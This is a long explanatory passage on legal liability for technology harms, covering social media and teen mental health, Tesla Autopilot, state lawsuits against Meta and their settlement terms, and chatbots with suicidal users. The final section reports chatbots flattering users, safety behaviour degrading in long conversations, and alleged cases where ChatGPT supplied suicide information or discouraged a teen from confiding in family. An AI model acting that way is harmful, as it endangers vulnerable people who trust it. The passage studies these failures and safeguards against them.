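The jurors had to decide about one young woman, but researchers who study large numbers of teenagers have found much smaller and less consistent effects than you might expect from the trial.

In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. Something that explains so little of the variation can still harm many people, although many have taken the finding to mean that the harm is negligible. Suppose half of all teenagers use the app in the earlier example, which raises the risk of illness from 2 percent to 2.6 percent. Using it then explains only about 0.04 percent of the variation in who falls ill, but causes 6,000 illnesses among every million users.

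Studies of heavy users find larger differences. Kira Riehm and colleagues followed about 6,600 Americans aged 12 to 15 and reported in 2019 that those who used social media for more than three hours a day were about 1.6 to 2.4 times as likely as non-users to develop certain mental health problems, depending on the hours and the kind of problem. If social media use caused the whole difference, the chance that it was responsible for a given heavy user's problem would be about 38 to 59 percent, a range that includes the legal threshold. It probably did not cause the whole difference, because unhappy teenagers may also spend more time online, as Krishna said of Kaley.

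Researchers can partly deal with that difficulty by following the same children over time. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study tracks nearly 12,000 American children, and Bagot is one of its investigators. Using its data, Jason Nagata and colleagues reported in 2025 that when a child's social media use rose, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later. More symptoms did not predict more use. But a University of Manchester team that followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years found no evidence that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression the next year.

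Experiments give better evidence of cause, though most involve adults and last only a few weeks. Before the 2020 US election, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook and Instagram users to deactivate their accounts for six weeks. Compared with people who stopped for only one week, their emotional state improved slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The Instagram benefit came mainly from women under 25, which gives some support to the view that averages hide a more vulnerable group. Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments in 2024 and found an average effect that he could not distinguish from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch objected that Ferguson had mixed very short breaks, which may cause something like withdrawal, with longer ones, which tend to help.

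Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time from 2004, so Luca Braghieri and colleagues could compare students who already had access with similar students who did not. Students' mental health worsened modestly after Facebook arrived. This is some of the best causal evidence available, but it fits a case like Kaley's poorly, because early Facebook had no like button and no endless feed of recommended videos. The students may have suffered from comparing themselves with their friends, which they could do without any of the features that her lawyers called addictive.

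This means that a typical teenager could not win by citing population studies. She would need evidence about herself, such as records showing that her symptoms followed changes in her use, or testimony from a therapist who treated her and has no stake in the lawsuit. The jury could still have been right about Kaley, who started unusually young and used the services unusually heavily.

### Sharing fault with a driver

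The division of responsibility in *Benavides v. Tesla* was more complete than in Kaley's case, because the jury could assign a share to someone other than the company. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

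Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator and was overriding part of the system. The plaintiffs accepted that he had been careless but argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had done too little to keep them attentive, and had encouraged them to trust it too much. On that view, Tesla made an old danger worse. Drivers reached for things on the floor long before Autopilot, but a driver who believes the car is monitoring the road may take longer to look up.

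In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent, and set total compensation at about $129 million. Under Florida law each party generally pays only for its own share of the fault, so Tesla owed about $43 million. Some other states use joint and several liability, under which the victims could collect the entire sum from Tesla, leaving it to recover McGee's part from him. That rule protects victims when one wrongdoer has no money, but it can make a company with a small share of the fault pay for almost everything. In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share for pain and distress.

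The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which raised its total to about $243 million. Tesla therefore owed nearly twice the victims' entire compensation, although it was only one third to blame. Punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant behaved, so the driver's fault did not reduce them as it reduced Tesla's share of the compensation.

Tesla appealed, and on 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting it, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site Electrek. They asked the federal appeals court to set the verdict aside, or at least to cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation, the limit they said Florida law requires. The states argue that very large awards discourage useful innovation. If the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation,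 the cap would reduce the punitive award to about $129 million. It would not change the jury's finding that Tesla was 33 percent responsible. Tesla would still owe about $172 million in total, although the jury thought the driver was twice as much to blame.

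## Remedies for harm spread across a population

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a single trial could decide what the company owed for one crash. Such lawsuits work much less well when a technology does a little harm to many people. The video app in an earlier example caused 6,000 extra illnesses among a million users, a loss of $600 million, but few of the people who fell ill could prove that the app was responsible. If 60 of them have good evidence in their own cases and win $100,000 each, the maker pays only $6 million, which may be less than it would cost to change the recommender.

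Many people with good evidence would never sue, because expert witnesses and weeks in court can cost more than they could hope to recover. A class action, in which one lawsuit covers many people, solves this problem if everyone's loss has the same cause and a court can calculate it from records, as with Robodebt. It works poorly for mental illness, because the lawyers would have to argue about whether each person's illness had other causes, such as their childhood.

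Damages also leave the design alone. The K.G.M. verdict did not require Meta or YouTube to change a single feature.

### How governments sue instead

A government can sue on behalf of a whole population and may not have to show which of the app's users would have stayed well without it. American state attorneys general have relied mainly on two kinds of claim.

One remedy is consumer protection law. Every state has a statute against deceptive business practices, and most of these statutes also cover unfair ones. The attorney general has to prove that the company misled people or treated them unfairly, but usually not that any particular person was harmed. The court can then impose a penalty for each violation. If a company falsely told two million users that its app was safe for children, and each user counts as a violation worth up to $5,000, the maximum penalty is $10 billion. The penalty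 depends heavily on how the court counts violations, and may have little to do with how much harm the company did.

The other is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as health or safety. Traditional examples are a blocked highway and a factory that fouls a river. The rules vary by state, but a government generally has to prove that:

- the right belongs to the public in common, and is more than many people's separate rights not to be hurt;
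- the interference is both substantial and unreasonable;
- the defendant caused it or contributed to it;
- in some states, the defendant controlled whatever was doing the harm at the time.

The hardest question is often whether the right is a public one. A court might regard eating disorders in 6,000 teenagers as 6,000 private injuries, rather than as harm to something everybody shares, such as a river.

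The usual remedy is abatement, which means ending the nuisance. A court can order the defendant to stop, to clean up, or to pay someone else to clean up. Abatement money pays to remove a danger or treat its continuing effects, and usually goes into a fund with a set purpose, whereas compensation pays victims for losses they have suffered and can be spent as they like. A judge normally sets the amount of abatement money by estimating what the removal or treatment will cost.

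That cost can be far more than the defendant's share of the harm. If 26,000 of the app's users are ill and treatment costs $10,000 each, treating them all costs $260 million. The app caused only 6,000 of the illnesses, which would cost $60 million to treat, but a clinic cannot tell those patients from the others. The judge has to decide whether the maker should pay for the whole programme or for 23 percent of it.

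### Tobacco, lead paint and opioids

For about forty years, smokers who sued cigarette companies nearly always lost, often because jurors thought they had chosen to smoke. From 1994, states sued to recover what they had spent on treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. In these cases, the companies could not argue that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke. In November 1998, 46 states settled with the largest manufacturers for about $206 billion over 25 years. The other four had already settled for about $40 billion. The companies also gave up billboards, cartoon characters and other advertising that appealed to children.

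The tobacco settlement did not resolve whether public nuisance law applies to cigarettes. It also let the states spend the money as they wished, and most have put only a few percent of it into preventing smoking. Because the payments rise and fall with cigarette sales, the states have a financial interest in people continuing to smoke.

Ten California cities and counties sued over lead paint, which can damage children's brains when it flakes or turns to dust. ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams, or companies they had taken over, had promoted the paint decades earlier for use inside homes. In 2014 a judge ordered the three companies to pay $1.15 billion into an abatement fund. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeal court agreed that they were liable because they had promoted the paint knowing that it endangered children, but it limited their liability to homes built before 1951.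 That reduced the fund to $409 million, and in 2019 the companies settled for $305 million. Rhode Island's highest court had rejected a similar claim in 2008, partly because the paint makers no longer controlled the paint when it poisoned children.

Companies that made, distributed or sold opioid painkillers have agreed to pay more than $50 billion to American governments, mostly without a trial. Two state supreme courts that examined the legal theory, public nuisance, rejected it. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court reversed a judge's order that Johnson & Johnson pay $465 million for one year of treatment and prevention. It reasoned that selling a lawful product seldom violates a public right, that the company had no control over the pills after selling them, and that it might otherwise be liable for them forever. In Ohio, a federal judge ordered CVS, Walgreens and Walmart to pay two counties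 $650 million. The Ohio Supreme Court then ruled in 2024 that the state's product liability statute had abolished public nuisance claims over the sale of products, even where the government asks only for abatement.

These rulings may help social media companies less than they appear to. A paint company cannot easily remove paint from walls, but Meta still runs Instagram and can change it quickly, so the Oklahoma court's point about control hardly applies to it. The Ohio rule would protect a platform only if its service counts as a product, which platforms have usually denied to avoid product liability. The objection about public rights, however, applies to apps as much as to pills.

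### Regulation without legislation

Critics of these lawsuits say that attorneys general and judges are making policy for entire industries without a vote in any legislature. Public nuisance law is so vague that a company can obey every statute and still learn years later that it was breaking the law. A judge who designs a treatment programme or an age check is doing a regulator's work, usually without the staff a regulator has.

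Supporters reply that legislatures wrote the consumer-protection statutes and that voters elect most attorneys general. A legislature that dislikes a result can change the law, as Ohio's did for products and Congress did for guns. Lawsuits also uncover documents that legislators seldom see. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, notes that the states suing Meta relied heavily on the company's own research.

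This reply is more convincing for verdicts than for settlements. After a verdict, the losing company can appeal, and a higher court can explain what the law requires. In a settlement, the parties write the rules, and the judge decides only whether to accept them.

### New Mexico's child-safety case

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023. His office had set up a profile for a fictitious 13-year-old girl, and he said sexual content and messages from predators quickly flooded it. In early 2026 a jury found that Meta had wilfully violated the state's Unfair Practices Act, with penalties of $375 million. That equals 75,000 violations at the act's maximum of $5,000 each.

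Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the public nuisance claim on 6 August. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million to address harm to young people (CBS News' *New Mexico court orders Meta and Instagram to pay $567M*). He compared the company to a factory emitting "noxious pollution", according to TechRadar's *Meta is officially labeled as a 'public nuisance'*. The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026) reports that $420 million is for treatment. The rest is for prevention, screening, referrals and running the programme.

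Biedscheid called Meta's platforms a "significant contributing factor" in the state's youth mental health crisis. That phrase could describe a company responsible for a tenth of the crisis or half of it. Meta's share matters because an abatement fund may treat teenagers whose illnesses have nothing to do with Instagram.

The judge also ordered Meta to make design changes over five years, according to *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Meta must keep improving its age checks and try to build, within two years, a model that better identifies users under 13. It must also make underage accounts easier to report and create a portal where school administrators can flag them. These changes mainly help Meta find children who are too young to have an account, and would do little for a 14-year-old whose feed is making her ill.

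Torrez also wanted changes to the recommendation systems. Biedscheid refused to order them because doing so could conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment. He also did not make Meta end encrypted messaging. Meta said it would appeal. Including the jury's penalties, it owes about $942 million in this case.

### The $25 billion penalty

New Mexico's largest award against Meta came in a separate lawsuit that had little to do with children's mental health. The case arose from the use of Facebook users' data by Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion*, 2026). A jury found that Meta had misled people about privacy, misinformation and hate speech, and counted 43,899,720 wilful violations of the Unfair Practices Act (Hendricks, *'No corporation is too powerful'*, 2026), or roughly 20 for every resident of the state.

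At $5,000 per violation, the penalty would have been about $219 billion. On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew set Meta's penalty at $25 billion, or about $570 per violation, although he wrote that the state was entitled to the larger sum (Rio Grande Sun's *NM Judge Orders Meta to Pay State $25B* (2026)). Interest of 15 percent a year adds $3.75 billion in the first year. Meta expects to win on appeal, according to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026). It has an obvious argument, because the US Constitution bars excessive fines. In August, 48 states had accepted a total of $459 million to settle complaints about Facebook sharing users' data. New Mexico's penalty is 54 times as large, though it covers more kinds of statement.

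A penalty for misleading statements is an indirect way to make a product safer, because Meta could avoid another penalty either by improving Facebook or by promising less about it.

### What Meta agreed to pay the states

A coalition of states sued Meta in federal court in 2023, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children and had misled the public about the risks. They also accused it of breaking the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act by collecting data from children under 13. The trial began in Oakland on 18 August 2026, and the parties settled eight days later.

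The settlement was a consent judgment, an agreement that a court enters as its own order. A judge has discretion over whether to approve one (parties' joint motion, published by the Oregon Department of Justice, 2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved this one on the day the parties filed it, after questioning the lawyers about its details (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). Meta denies liability. By its terms, the agreement also establishes no standard of care, so it will be of little direct use to an injured person suing in negligence.

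News reports put the price at anywhere from $16.8 billion to $18 billion. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online advertising, added up the sums in the settlement documents:

| Payment | Amount | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten annual instalments | $11.66 billion | Yes |
| Complaints about sharing users' data | $0.46 billion | Yes |
| The states' legal costs | $0.08 billion | Yes |
| Ten further instalments | $5.02 billion | Only if rivals follow |
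| Maximum | $17.21 billion | |

About $12.2 billion is therefore guaranteed. *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026) gives the lowest figure, which roughly matches the total without the data-sharing payment. Meta (2026) announced the highest, about $18 billion, with $12.7 billion guaranteed and $5.3 billion conditional. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, reports in *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) that the $18 billion includes a separate agreement with Texas. ComplexDiscovery puts Texas's share at more than $1 billion. Meta also included Texas when it counted 52 attorneys general, while California's attorney general counted 51 without it.

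Meta pays the conditional $5 billion only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept similar time limits and age checks, and if any of them with annual profits above $10 billion also owes the states a comparable sum. If these conditions are not met within ten years, Meta keeps the money. The states therefore have a financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors.

The guaranteed instalments total about $1.17 billion a year, less than two days of Meta's advertising revenue at its second-quarter 2026 rate. The agreement lists suitable uses for the money, such as crisis lines and youth mental health programmes, but does not require states to spend it on them. The tobacco settlement gave states similar freedom.

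### The terms as safe states

The design changes are more interesting than the money because they are in effect a set of safe states for a social media app. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) stresses that the changes are legally binding. By contrast, Facebook's managers could switch off the 2020 emergency measures whenever they chose.

| Term | What triggers it | Who can lift it |
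|---|---|---|
| Two-hour daily limit | Total time on Facebook and Instagram | A parent |
| Night block | The clock, from midnight to 6 a.m. | A parent |
| Pauses | 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day | Nobody, but the teenager can then continue |
| Hidden like counts | An account Meta treats as a teenager's | A parent |
| No cosmetic-surgery filters | An account Meta treats as a teenager's | Nobody |
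| Feed without personal recommendations | The teenager or a parent selects it | The teenager, unless a parent chose it |
| Autoplay off | The teenager or a parent selects it | The teenager, unless a parent chose it |

The daily limit is the strongest of these terms. It starts automatically, and a teenager cannot switch it off. Meta also has to look for other accounts belonging to the same person and count the time spent on all of them together. When a parent relaxes the limit, Meta must ask how long the change should last, which makes it less likely that a parent who gives in on one tired evening will remove the protection permanently.

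However, its trigger is crude. The girl could watch 240 half-minute clips about dieting in two hours, and the limit does not depend on what she watches or how ill she is. It also excludes messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes. A time-based trigger is still practical because Meta can measure time exactly and apply the limit without judging anyone's posts.

The feed without recommendations would help her more, because it shows only accounts she follows, in chronological order. But she or a parent has to choose it. Meta must offer this feed when it identifies a new teenage account and every 90 days after that, unless the teenager turns the reminders off. A girl absorbed in her recommended clips is unlikely to accept. If she already follows dieting accounts, the feed will still show their posts.

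The night block also protects sleep, because a teenager who has used only half an hour still has to stop at midnight. Notifications stop from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and during school hours for most of the year. Messaging rightly remains available throughout, because a teenager in trouble at two in the morning may need to reach a friend, though a classmate can use the same exception to bully her.

The California Attorney General's official summary, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), overstates one term. It describes "a ban" on displaying like counts to users under 18, but the agreement lets a supervising parent restore them.

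### Checking age

Nearly all of these protections depend on Meta knowing that a user is under 18. If it mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, she loses the daily limit, the night block and the rest at once. In engineering terms, this is a shared cause of failure, as when two safeguards run on one power supply.

The agreement reduces the danger with a fail-safe default. Meta may initially accept a new user's claim to be an adult, but it must treat her as a teenager if it has not assessed her age after 14 days or if she declines an additional check. Uncertainty therefore leads to more protection, though this inconveniences adults who would rather not prove their age.

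Within a year, a commercially available method must misclassify no more than 10 percent of users aged 16 and 17 as adults, and no more than 3 percent of those aged 13 to 15. The initial limits for Meta's own methods are higher, at 14 and 7 percent. Teenagers misclassified as adults would lose the protections.

A teenager can also try more than once. Meta must cap attempts at six per method over two years. If each attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly passing her as an adult, she would succeed at least once with probability

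1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47 percent.

Repeated scans of the same face tend to give the same answer, so the real figure should be lower for any one method. She could also try a different method.

### Measuring the effect

An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years and report to the states. Meta must supply data on how well it links a teenager's accounts and on how the pauses work for heavy users. An accredited outside tester must examine the age checks every year. These requirements will provide much better evidence than researchers had about Facebook's emergency measures.

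Most of these measurements show whether the safeguards operate, not whether teenagers get healthier. The girl's eating disorder could get worse even if every limit worked perfectly. According to Meta, the agreement will also create an independent research foundation and give it data from users who consent. Platformer, a technology newsletter, is skeptical about how much freedom the foundation's researchers will have. The teenagers who consent may also differ from those who don't, for instance by being less ill or having more attentive parents.

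If Meta introduces the limits only where it has to, researchers could also estimate their effect by comparing how teenagers' sleep and mental health change in Georgia, which joined the settlement, and in Florida, which did not. They would need surveys or medical records from before the limits began, and should collect them soon. Meta has until late December 2026 to introduce the pauses and the feed option, and until about late February 2027 to make other changes.

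### What critics and Meta think of the settlement

Some child-safety advocates were pleased. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and media, called the settlement imperfect but said it included many protections the group had been fighting for, as Jackson (2026) reports in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*. Torrez thought it was weaker than what New Mexico had won, according to Fortune (2026). He has a point about the money, since New Jersey has over four times New Mexico's population but is guaranteed about $526 million over ten years, less than the fund Biedscheid ordered. But New Mexico could still lose its money on appeal.

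Other critics think the settlement goes too far. AEI lists complaints that age checks threaten privacy and anonymity, that the deal is "regulatory capture via litigation", and that some terms would violate the First Amendment if a statute imposed them. Biedscheid's refusal to order algorithm changes gives the constitutional complaint some support. The usual answer is that Meta agreed to the terms and a company may give up its own rights, but teenagers also have a right to read and speak online, and they did not agree. The constitutional complaint is weakest for terms that a parent can lift and stronger for age checks, which also affect adults.

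Meta presents the agreement as a new industry standard. It argues that teenagers restricted on one app move to another, so the limits will work only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. Meta has an interest in making this argument, because it doesn't want to lose users to rivals without limits. The objection is still serious, because any estimate of the limits' benefit has to account for the time teenagers spend on other apps.

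Under the agreement, if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent limits, Meta's daily limit would fall to one hour per app, its night block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and both would last ten years. Otherwise, they end after five years. Limits that expire because competitors are less careful are a weak safe state, since teenagers will need protection just as much in the sixth year.

The settlement ended the states' trial before Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, could testify. Meta had also settled the test case that was due to follow K.G.M.'s in Los Angeles. Neither case produced a verdict on whether the design of Meta's apps had harmed anyone. Individuals and school districts can still bring their own claims, because the states' agreement does not release those claims.

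## A worked case: a chatbot and a suicidal user

A chatbot's maker has more control over the danger to a vulnerable teenager than a video app's maker does, and fewer other people to blame. The app shows her clips that other people made, whereas the chatbot generates its own replies and fits them to what she types. Suppose a 16-year-old student who has thought about suicide on and off for a year starts using a general-purpose chatbot for homework. A few weeks later, she is telling it how she feels.

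### How a conversation can deepen a crisis

The loss to prevent is that the student's crisis gets worse. The hazard is that the chatbot keeps producing replies that strengthen her wish to die or help her act on it.

One cause is that chatbots learn to agree with users. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of replies, and people like replies that agree with them. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in 2023 that people sometimes preferred a well-written reply that endorsed their mistake to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model flatter users and reinforce their doubts and anger, and OpenAI thought a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. Agreeing with someone who wants praise for an essay does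 little harm, but agreeing with the student when she writes that nobody would miss her could be fatal. She may also rate such replies highly and come back more often as she gets worse, so the feedback is as misleading as the video app's.

A chatbot that stores details from earlier chats can seem to know her better than her friends do, and can carry a hopeless theme from one evening to the next. But without memory, it can miss a warning. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that an ordinary-looking request may mean something different if the user showed signs of distress earlier, possibly in a separate conversation. OpenAI therefore introduced "safety summaries", short model-written notes on earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern.

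Long conversations are dangerous even if the safeguards never weaken. Suppose 1 reply in 100 to a distressed user is harmful, and the failures are independent. Over 300 replies, the chance of at least one harmful reply is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

The safeguards can also weaken. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows, in a post quoted in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. This probably happens because the model generates each reply from the conversation so far, so hundreds of intimate messages can outweigh what it learned in training.

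There is less evidence from controlled research. Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and reported in 2025 that the heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on it. The participants decided how much to use it, so the loneliness may have come first. Also in 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, repeating each question 100 times per chatbot. The chatbots handled the most and least dangerous questions much as clinicians would, but were inconsistent on those in between. Neither team tested long conversations with people in crisis, which would be hard to do ethically.

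OpenAI's own tests suggest large improvements. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 followed the company's rules in 91 percent of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77 percent. But the clinicians who rated such replies agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so it is often unclear what the right reply was. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by another 50 percent. It gave no starting figure, but a score can rise by half only if it starts at 67 percent or lower.

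Common Sense Media, an outside tester, was less satisfied. In October 2026 it rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk", partly because the chatbot did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026).

### Choosing a response

Once software detects that the student may be in danger, the chatbot's maker can choose from several safe states. Each can harm her or someone the software flagged by mistake.

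| Response | How it could help her | How it could harm her | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | Withholds dangerous information | She feels rejected, or asks again and calls it fiction | A nurse or novelist gets no answer |
| Refer her to a crisis line | Puts a trained person within reach | She learns to ignore a repeated message | Brief annoyance |
| End the chat | Stops harmful replies at once | Leaves her alone at the worst moment, or drives her to a less careful chatbot | Lost work |
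| Alert a parent | Brings someone who can be with her | A hostile parent makes things worse, or she stops confiding in anyone | A family has a needless scare and loses some trust |
| Have a person review the chat | Catches the software's mistakes | Takes time she may not have | A stranger reads private messages |

A chatbot can withhold dangerous details and still keep talking, rather than refuse or carry on as before. OpenAI calls this approach "safe completion". In September 2025 the company also began sending some conversations that showed acute distress to slower "reasoning" models, which it said applied safety rules more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Someone flagged by mistake only waits a little longer for a reply.

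OpenAI also lets parents link their accounts to a teenager's and receive alerts. For adults, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that lets a user nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation. Trained staff then decide whether to send the alert, and OpenAI aims to make that decision in under an hour, according to IT Brief UK. The alert contains no transcript, and OpenAI says it may not always reflect what the user is going through (Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*).

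Telling the user first respects her privacy and may prompt her to speak to someone. It could also frighten her into closing the app before help arrives. The feature does not help a person so isolated that she has nobody to nominate.

Some users object to human review. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies had reviewed millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

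### What a detector gets wrong

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Its May 2026 post does not update the figure. About 5 percent of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in any year, and some of them would mention those thoughts to a chatbot, so the estimate does not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. The estimate is also uncertain, because if 0.05 percent of users were counted wrongly, they would make up a third of it.

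Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of true cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. For every million weekly users, 1,500 of them in danger, the results are:

| | In danger | Not in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 |

Only about 12 percent of the people it flags are in danger. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

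The response therefore has to be tolerable for someone who is not in danger. A more careful model and a crisis referral meet that condition, but alerting 9,985 families by mistake does not. Checking every flag by hand would take about 4,700 reviewers. With 100 million weekly users, the detector would flag about 1.13 million people a week, and if each review takes ten minutes, one person can do 240 in a 40-hour week. OpenAI describes its reviewers as "a small team", so it presumably sends them only the most serious cases.

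A stricter detector might catch 40 percent of true cases and wrongly flag only 1 person in 10,000. Per million users, it would find 600 people in danger but miss the other 900. It would also flag about 100 people by mistake, so six alerts in seven would be justified. Designers can use both detectors, with the sensitive one triggering mild responses and the strict one triggering human review and alerts.

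Either detector should be separate from the chatbot, because otherwise one fault can disable both the conversation's safeguards and the alarm. A model that has drifted into agreeing with the student that her life is hopeless is a poor check on whether she is in danger.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, a service where users chat with fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company that makes the service, along with the company's two founders and Google. She alleged that they had recklessly released a dangerous product to teenagers and that her son had become dependent on it.

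In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of the case go ahead. The companies had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. According to Futurism, Conway replied that they "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of program behind a chatbot). She was not ready to treat the output as speech at that stage of the case, but she did not rule that chatbot output can never be speech.

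Conway also allowed product liability claims, provided they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas expressed in it. That distinction is clear for a missing age check but less clear for a chatbot's tendency to agree with users, which results from the design but appears only in what the chatbot says. Conway dismissed the claim that the companies had intentionally caused Setzer emotional distress.

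The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning and no jury considered whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death. Other judges may follow the ruling but do not have to.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Anyone who wins damages from a company in that position may collect little of the money. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, expects the technology to stay in use under licence.

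### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August his parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that it mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as he did. Their lawyers say they will prove that OpenAI rushed the chatbot to market for profit (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*).

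According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nothing stopped the conversations. If this is true, the system had a signal that something was wrong, which the video app lacks. But a safety device also needs a force to move it to a safe state, and the system had none.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In November 2025 it told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported recurring suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). He had also told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). OpenAI also said he had broken its terms of use, which required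 a parent's permission and prohibited users from bypassing its safeguards.

Raine's case is now one of the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* in San Francisco, where one judge manages similar lawsuits together. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) covers the original group, in which the people who died were between 16 and 48 years old. By July 2026 there were about two dozen cases, and lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman was still settling which lawyers would lead for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026), so a trial could be a long way off.

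### The suits of 2026

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state alleges that the company's chatbot is unsafe, played a part in mass shootings and led some users to take their own lives. Florida also wants to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026).

Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. They also accuse it of using flattery and imitated emotion to build dependency, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Their case is easier to prove than the Raines' because a state can usually prove deception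 without showing that the chatbot caused any particular death.

Private plaintiffs sued in the same week. One suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness. His family alleges that three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation whose lawyers represent them. Two adults, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis, from which they are recovering. In another October suit, parents allege that their daughter, who had epilepsy, died after ChatGPT wrote a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

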